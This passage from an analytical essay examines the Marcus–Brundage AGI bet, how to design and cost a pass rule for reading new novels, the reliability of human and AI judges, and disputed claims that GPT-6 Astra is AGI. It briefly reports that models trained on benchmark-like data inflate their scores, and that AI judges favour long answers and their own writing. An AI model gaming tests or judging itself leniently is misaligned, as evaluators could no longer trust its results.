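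*Jaws* would be a poor choice for a real test because the web is full of discussion of it. Another commenter suggested using something released in the previous week. The procedure works just as well with a new film, as long as the panel finishes before reviews and summaries reach the system.

### Who should judge?

Expert panels are the usual choice for judging difficult work, but experts often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals to compare unlabeled pieces of work from their own occupation, some by AI models and some by people. Two experts reached the same verdict 71% of the time. If each comparison had two possible verdicts, only one of them right, and experts made mistakes independently, each expert would be right about 82% of the time, a majority of three about 92%, and a majority of five about 96%. The gain from adding experts would be smaller if they shared a prejudice,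 such as a dislike of a certain style.

The same study shows that a single verdict is unreliable. When other experts reviewed cases that GPT-5 had lost to a human, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. Assessing a piece of work also took an expert 109 minutes on average, which costs about $86 at ordinary wages.

Blind comparison with human work suits obituaries, briefs and screenplays, which have no list of right answers. Judges only have to say which of two texts they prefer, so nobody has to define "engaging". A system exactly as good as the people it competes with would win only about half of the comparisons, so setting the pass mark at a majority of wins would require it to be better than human. It is also hard to keep judges blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files but did not change the style, and OpenAI's models often used long dashes, while Grok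 sometimes referred to itself by name.

The method of comparison can matter as much as the judges. In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, 2025), students who used a complicated scheme for marking errors rated nearly 60% of the human literary translations as no better than machine translations. A much simpler method, picking the best and worst versions, identified the human translations 80% to 100% of the time.

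Crowds of ordinary people cost less than experts, and for some tasks they are the right judges in principle. The novel task requires inferences that would be "clear to ordinary people", and a professor of literature may be a poor judge of what is clear to them. Paritosh and Marcus suggested drawing the players in their question-writing game from the group the test is meant to represent, such as second-graders or doctors. But crowds agree only when the question is clear. Karpinska and colleagues' readers almost always agreed on true-or-false claims, while Surge AI's workers split evenly over whether a picture of a llama with a bell was correct.

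AI models are by far the cheapest judges, and researchers have compared their judgments with people's on several kinds of material. Bonomo and colleagues had models mark answers about books. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) tested AI judges on retold stories, and *SecRespond* (2026) tested them on reports from AI agents that investigate computer break-ins. The table shows the results, with a different measure in most rows. Correlations and kappa both equal 1 when agreement is perfect.

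| Material | AI judges and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues: share of identical verdicts | 66% | 71% |
| Answers about books, Bonomo and colleagues: correlation when the AI has a plot summary | 0.52 to 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Retold stories, *Retell, Reward, Repeat*: correlation for three AI judges | 0.25 to 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Responses to break-ins, *SecRespond*: weighted kappa | 0.94 | Not measured |

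Gemini 3 Flash judged the stories about as well as an average person, and the other two AI judges, both smaller open models, did worse. Matching an average person is a low standard here because the people agreed only loosely with each other. AI judges did best on the break-ins, where a detailed rubric described what a good response contains. The wording of the rubric may therefore matter more than whether a person or a model applies it.

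The figures for books are very uncertain because they come from ranking only seven systems. The 95% confidence interval for the judge with a correlation of 0.69 runs from 0.33 to 0.98. Without a plot summary, the correlations fell to between 0.33 and 0.45. Bonomo and colleagues explain that a question can have several good answers, and that the summary lets the judge recognize ones that the answer key omits. A new novel has no summary, so the organizers would have to write one.

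Ranking systems is also easier than deciding whether one answer passes, which usually requires rating that answer individually. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, finds that AI judges rank story-writing systems much as people do, but that their ratings of individual stories correlate only moderately or weakly with people's.

A fixed pass mark is also a problem if a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that high agreement can hide a consistent difference in scores, and cites evidence that AI models mark essays lower than people do. If an AI judge ranked every system correctly but marked each one three points too low, a system with a true score of 95% would fail a test with a pass mark of 93%. Organizers can measure this difference by having people mark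 a sample of the same answers, and then adjust the pass mark. AI judges may also favor long answers, answers in a certain position and their own writing.

AI judges can agree with themselves or with other models and still be wrong, so checking for such agreement isn't enough. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that three small models gave identical verdicts on 72% to 77% of comparisons of professional work, about the rate for human experts. The models could still share the same mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. It also cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human raters better than one large model did.

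Answers about a new novel are especially hard to mark automatically, because a model that could do so reliably could almost pass the test itself. In 2024 the best AI rater in *FABLES*, Claude 3 Opus given the whole book, had an F1 score of only 58.2% on false claims, too low to replace human readers. Newer models are probably much better, but someone would have to check them against human readers before relying on them.

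### A pass condition for the novel task

The following rule is one way to put these points together. Its numbers are choices, and other reasonable people might change them.

1. **Books.** The organizers list all new English-language novels for adults that major publishers released in the past month, remove sequels, and draw 20 at random. All must be newer than the system's training data.
2. **Questions.** For each novel, one reader writes 30 questions about plot, character, conflict and motive, most of which go beyond the literal text. Two other readers answer them independently. The three then discard faulty or ambiguous questions, keep 20, and write down the range of acceptable answers.
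3. **Human baseline.** Three new readers, who had no part in choosing the questions, answer the 20. They may consult the book, since the system has it too.
4. **Help and cost.** Developers may use any harness within the cost limits of the bet, but they must fix it before the draw. The system gets the text of the novel and no web search, and nobody may help it during the test.
5. **Attempts.** The first answer counts, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Every answer, human or AI, must be plain prose of at most 60 words.
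6. **Judges.** The three people who prepared the questions mark all the answers without knowing who wrote them, and the majority decides. They judge only whether an answer is acceptable.
7. **Verdict.** The system passes if its overall score is no more than three percentage points below the readers' average, and if it has fewer than 14 acceptable answers on at most one novel.
8. **No entrants.** If no developer enters, the organizers test the strongest available models themselves. Until then the task counts as untested.

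New readers have to provide the baseline. The first three readers have already discarded the questions they disagreed about, so their own scores on the remaining questions would be too high.

If readers average 95% and results within a novel are as weakly correlated as assumed earlier, a system as good as the readers would pass about nine times in ten, and a system eight percentage points worse would pass about one time in twenty. The limit on how many novels a system can do badly on is meant to fail one that does very well on 18 books but completely misunderstands the other two.

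The test needs 400 final questions and six readers for each novel. Karpinska and colleagues paid their annotators roughly $18 to $30 an hour, and the novels in their study averaged about 98,600 words. The estimates below are based on pay of $25 an hour, a reading speed of 250 words a minute, three minutes to answer a question and two minutes to mark an answer.

| Work on one novel | Readers | Total hours | Cost |
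|---|---|---|---|
| Reading it | 6 | 39 | $985 |
| Writing 30 questions and choosing 20 | 1 | 5 | $125 |
| Answering the 30 draft questions | 2 | 3 | $75 |
| Answering the 20 final questions for the baseline | 3 | 3 | $75 |
| Marking 80 answers, three times each | 3 | 8 | $200 |
| Total | 6 | 58 | $1,460 |

For 20 novels, this comes to about 1,170 hours and $29,000, plus the books, the organizers' time and the cost of running the system. That is more than the $20,000 Brundage would pay if he lost the whole bet. It is also about 20 times as much as a test with true-or-false claims, mainly because the readers are paid to read.

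Two thirds of the money goes on reading, so the organizers could save by recruiting people who have already read the books for pleasure, as Karpinska and colleagues did. That would reduce the cost to about $9,500. The organizers would then have to wait until enough people had finished each novel, and exclude any book for which they couldn't find six readers. This would bias the sample towards bestsellers, but that is a fairly minor problem for a test on mainstream novels.

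## Does success or failure on these tasks settle whether a system is generally intelligent?

Greg Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI's official account did not use the term. Three days later, Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived and mentioned that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim, according to Fortune (2026). Huang plainly did, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't show that he was wrong.

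Marcus (2026) gave his first impressions of the model on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called it impressive and probably a genuine advance. He thought the key question was how robust its new abilities were, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also said that he knew of no AI that had succeeded on any of the ten tasks, and that he hoped to see whether Astra could make progress on them.

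When he answered Huang on 6 September, he thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI, which doesn't name them. This was slightly more generous than his earlier remark, but he may not have changed his mind, because that remark was about AI up to that point and he had barely had time to look at Astra when he made it. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he still held that Astra fell short of conventional definitions of AGI, despite its progress in areas such as programming. Brundage does not seem to have published a verdict on Astra.

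AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's time and found that nobody had evaluated the model on some of the abilities those tests cover. It also noted that the Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable internal model, not from Astra. Someone who credits "AI" with both the proof and the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 is combining the abilities of two systems.

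Brockman's own description of AGI gives another way to check his verdict. R&D World reports that in spring 2026 he put OpenAI at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expected a "jagged" AGI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. OpenAI's figures for Astra include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores seem low for a system that can do "almost any" such task, but they don't refute him, since people might also fail many of the same tasks.

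### How the forecasts fit together

Two of the Metaculus forecasts from January 2025 were 99% for AI doing the novel task before 2030 and 83% for Marcus winning his bet with Brundage. One person could hold both views, though they may seem to favor opposite sides.

The later deadline explains only a little of the difference. Suppose the novel task had the same chance of being solved in each of the five years from 2025 to 2029. A 99% chance over five years then implies about 94% over the three years the bet allows (1 − 0.01^(3/5)). The same calculation reduces the forecasters' 90% for the proofs to 75%.

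The prize-level tasks affect the bet's outcome much more than the other seven. A forecaster might give each of those seven a 90% chance by the end of 2027, and the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks 12% each. If the tasks are independent, Brundage's chance of winning would be 17%, the same as the Metaculus figure. But the forecaster would still expect AI to pass between six and seven of the ten tasks on average. A victory for Marcus would therefore show that AI had not reached the bet's threshold, but not that it was generally incompetent.

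The Metaculus question may also be worded differently from the bet. Its title is about whether AI can read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, and doesn't mention new novels or a ban on reviews. A system could meet that description with an old novel like *Black Beauty* without satisfying the judges of the bet. The odds are also nearly two years old, so they reflect what forecasters expected before the models of 2026 existed.

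### Can performance show general intelligence?

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale has excellent construct validity for weight but very little for health. A test of general intelligence is harder to validate than a scale because there is no independent measurement of general intelligence to compare it with.

In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, Chen and others argued that AI had already reached AGI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in the same journal and a longer version on Marcus's blog. They say the essay rests largely on language models' performance on many tests, including the Turing test. They object that success on individual tasks, however impressive, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

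The dispute is easier to follow with Bayes' rule, which says how much a result should change one's mind:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | general) ÷ P(pass | not general)

The last two terms are the chance that a generally intelligent system would pass and the chance that a system without general intelligence would pass. The figures in this table are invented, but they show why some tests are much stronger evidence than others.

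| Test | General system passes | Other system passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar exam that developers can prepare for | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| Questions about a novel published last week | 95% | 20% | 4.8 | 0.06 |
| Writing a Pulitzer-caliber book | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 | 0.999 |

Passing the familiar exam is weak evidence of general intelligence, because a well-prepared system without it would probably pass too. Failing to write a great book is even weaker evidence against general intelligence, since nearly every human fails too. Writing a great book would be stronger evidence, but only if specialized systems rarely produce one. Specialized systems can do things that hardly any human can, as Deep Blue did in chess without general intelligence.

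Breadth is the best argument for Chen and others' position. If a system passes ten familiar exams in different subjects, and each pass is separate evidence, the odds that it is generally intelligent rise by a factor of about 21 (the unrounded ratio, 0.95 ÷ 0.70, to the power of 10). But if developers prepare their models for every well-known exam, that preparation explains all ten passes, and together they may provide little more evidence than one. The argument therefore depends on whether the passes have a common explanation other than general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think they do. They say developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them, and they cite medical studies in which models became unstable after small changes to the material.

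They also make a weaker argument from economics. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labor and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This forecast depends on costs and on how quickly companies adopt AI, as well as on what AI can do. A generally intelligent machine that cost more to run than an employee's salary would add little to productivity. They also note that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, but new technology often takes years to pay off, so this is poor evidence about how intelligent AI is.

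### Does the same argument undermine Marcus's lists?

Marcus's ten tasks also test performance, so an objection to inferring intelligence from performance could apply to them, depending on which part of the argument one accepts.

The complaint about gaming mostly doesn't apply to the lists, because much of their material is new. In the table's terms, new material makes a system without general intelligence less likely to pass. Someone can therefore consistently distrust benchmark scores and still put some trust in these tasks, just as an employer can ignore exam grades and rely on a trial week.

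Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and argue that behavior alone can't reveal whether a system has abilities such as judgment and reliable generalization, because very different processes can produce similar behavior. One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people. The pigeons could do this with new photographs, but nobody concludes that they could reason about people in general.

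A more recent example compares how people and language models judge news sources. Their final verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers.

In both examples, a difference in process led to a difference in behavior that a wider test could find. The pigeons would fail as soon as someone asked them to do anything else with the photographs, and the models differed visibly from people once the researchers looked at uncertain cases as well as final verdicts. It is therefore sensible to test more kinds of behavior, as the lists try to do. The examples don't show that behavior can never be enough. If that were true, a system that passed all ten tasks would still not have shown general intelligence, and the bet with Brundage would measure something else.

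Mechanisms also seem a poor basis for settling the question, because nobody agrees on which ones general intelligence requires. Marcus himself defined AGI in 2022 by what a system can do, in terms of flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability. He still cares about mechanisms, and was disappointed that OpenAI had revealed so little about how Astra works. Knowing more would help researchers predict where the model will fail, but they would still need to test those predictions.

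Marcus and Brundage avoid most of this difficulty because they claim only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not proof. The argument against Chen and others does, however, rule out using the ten tasks to define AGI, so that any system that passed eight would count as one.

### Have the goalposts moved?

Defenders of AI often accuse its critics of setting a new test whenever a system passes the old one. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, makes this charge against Marcus. It says he helped to develop a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

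The dates don't support this order of events. Marcus and Brundage published the ten tasks in December 2024, and the definition that Forrester mentions came out in 2025. Forrester can fairly say that Marcus had a choice of standards in September 2026 and picked a very demanding one. The table compares Marcus's statements over the years.

| Date | Marcus's position | Effect on the standard |
|---|---|---|
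| May 2022 | AI must do at least three of five tasks to count as AGI; he predicts it won't by 2029 | Sets the standard |
| June 2024 | A single system must do all three | Stricter |
| December 2024 | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of generality | Stricter overall, because of the prize-level tasks, but no cooking and some tailoring allowed |
| 2025 | Co-signs a definition based on the abilities of a well-educated adult | No prize-level work needed |
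| September 2026 | Astra falls short of conventional definitions and may meet one or two of the ten tasks | Uses standards already published |

The single-system rule is a reasonable reading of the word "general", but it wasn't in the original challenge. In the article that raised the stake, Marcus (2022) wrote that "it would have to clear at least three" of the five benchmarks, but he didn't specify whether "it" could be several programs. The clarification would have looked like an excuse if a developer had met three benchmarks with separate programs before June 2024, but nobody had, so it did no harm.

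Adding the prize-level tasks was a bigger change. The terms of the bet disclose that some of the criteria come from an essay about matching leading humans, so the addition was not deceptive. But using the combined list to answer a question about AGI alone, as Marcus later did in his reply to Huang, is a problem.

The 2022 rule offers a good check on whether later changes to the standard have affected the verdict on Astra. Under that rule, AI must succeed at three of the five tasks. The novel and proofs tasks look the most attainable, but nobody has published a test of either under suitable conditions, and a third success would have to come from the film, kitchen or code task. Huang's claim would therefore be unproven by the old standard too, although AI is clearly much closer to meeting that standard than it was in 2022.

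The companies have changed their standards at least as much. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, the company's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. After the deal changed in April 2026, OpenAI's payments no longer depended on reaching AGI. At Astra's launch, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Tech Trenches also notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. A high GDPval score would not have proved AGI, but it would have been more relevant to the charter's definition than a score on puzzles.

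Huang has declared AGI twice. In March 2026 he meant an AI that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. In September he gave no definition. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, an opinion piece, argues that such claims help justify the companies' valuations. This may explain why executives like the word, but critics have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting these systems, and Forrester was promoting its own definition of AGI from August 2025. The lowest of Forrester's four stages is a strange use of "general", because it covers AGI that works within a specific domain under close supervision.

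Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 as a test that would signal AGI's arrival. Within months, Astra came close to a perfect score with one harness, but ARC Prize did not accept this as proof of AGI. This was consistent with what Chollet had said, since he had promised only that a rapid rise in scores would mean real progress. Readers who remembered only Semafor's description could still feel misled.

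Marcus deserves credit for publishing predictions that can turn out wrong, with deadlines and money attached. He deserves more credit for a correct prediction if it was surprising. Forecasters already expected him to win the 2024 bet, so winning it would be a modest achievement. But they were almost sure he would lose the five-task challenge. If AI systems have done fewer than three of the original five tasks by 2030, he will deserve more credit, because almost all of the forecasters will have been wrong.

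### Levels and percentages

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind, offers an alternative to lists of tasks for measuring AGI. It rates how many things a system can do separately from how well it does them. A system is "Competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. To reach one of these levels of AGI, a system must perform at that level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The researchers rated ChatGPT and similar models of the time as "Emerging" AGI, about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and thought "Competent" AGI was closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

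On this scale, succeeding at eight of the ten tasks requires at least one result at about the Virtuoso level or above. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if a system qualified as a Competent or Expert AGI. The scale's weakness is that it has no fixed set of tasks, so two people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the range of tasks was wide enough.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors including Marcus, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, and storing long-term memories. These broad abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to organize the results of human intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored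 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories because they could not keep learning from experience as a person does.

A profile like this is more informative than a pass-or-fail verdict because it shows which ability is missing. The total score can still mislead. A system that was perfect in nine areas and incapable in the tenth would score 90%, which sounds close to human, but a person who could never form a new memory would struggle in most jobs, even if their other abilities were excellent. Marcus's rules have the same weakness, because a system can fail two of the ten tasks completely and still win the bet for Brundage.

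Another problem with human tests, which Ernest Davis described, is that their designers take basic human abilities for granted. A set of ten abilities with fixed weights is also close to the curated collections of tasks that Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn against, though they cite the definition with approval because it stresses robustness and dependable generalization. Marcus's two positions are compatible if the scores only summarize evidence and a high total on familiar questions isn't enough to show general intelligence. But anyone who treats reaching a certain percentage as proof of general intelligence faces the construct validity problem again.

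The approaches also suit different purposes. The Hendrycks definition would help a researcher decide what to improve next, and the Levels would help someone compare AI with a workforce. The ten tasks are most useful for settling an argument between two people who have agreed in advance what would change their minds.

### What do the results say about scaling?

A system could pass every task on the lists without showing that scaling works, because developers have changed much more than the size of their models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Developers train such models to write out their working before answering, and reward them for correct answers. They also give models tools and more elaborate harnesses.

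Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after investments of about half a trillion dollars. A speaker at the World Science Festival went further, saying that most progress in the last couple of years had come from sources other than scaling, especially harnesses, which rely on classical programming such as loops and Python interpreters.

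The ARC-AGI-3 results partly test that claim. The best score on ARC Prize's common interface rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months, and most of this rise must have come from the models, because the interface was meant to be the same for all of them. But changing only Astra's harness then raised its score to almost 100%. The model and the harness both clearly matter, and their effects depend on each other, because a harness that stores notes helps only a model that can write good ones.

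The models' improvement still can't be credited to scaling alone. It might have come from larger networks, more data, more reasoning training or better methods, and OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell how much each contributed. Astra probably used a great deal of computing power, judging by the number of chips Huang mentioned, but that number doesn't show what the power was used for.

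Some of the disagreement is about what "scaling" means. If it means training larger models on more data, as critics usually intend, then developers have already gone beyond it, and almost nothing a reasoning model does could refute Marcus's claim about pure scaling. That also makes the claim less interesting, since it has little bearing on the systems companies now build. Defenders of scaling can count Astra as a success if the term covers any improvement that comes from more computing power, including reasoning training. But they could then say the same of nearly every advance in modern AI, so their claim risks becoming impossible to refute.

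Marcus, who had long argued that AI would need symbolic models, sees Astra as support for his view. ARC Prize reported that in one game the model kept compact notes on the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of various mechanisms, and worked out which control did what. Marcus called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of this kind. He has a point, but if Astra learned to write such notes through general training, defenders of scaling could also claim support, since nobody would have had to build the symbols in by hand.

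Failures are no easier to interpret than successes. If a model misunderstands a film, the cause could be a basic limit of neural networks or being shown too few frames per minute. If a later version did better, the second explanation would be more likely, but it would still be unclear whether size, training or tools had made the difference.

A company could find out by training a small and a large model, each with and without reasoning training. It would test all four versions on the same new novels, films and games, first with a minimal harness and then with a good one. If the large model without reasoning training did nearly as well as the large one with it, even with the minimal harness, that would be strong evidence for scaling in the narrow sense. If the large model without reasoning training stayed unreliable while the small reasoning model did well, the results would favor Marcus's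 argument.
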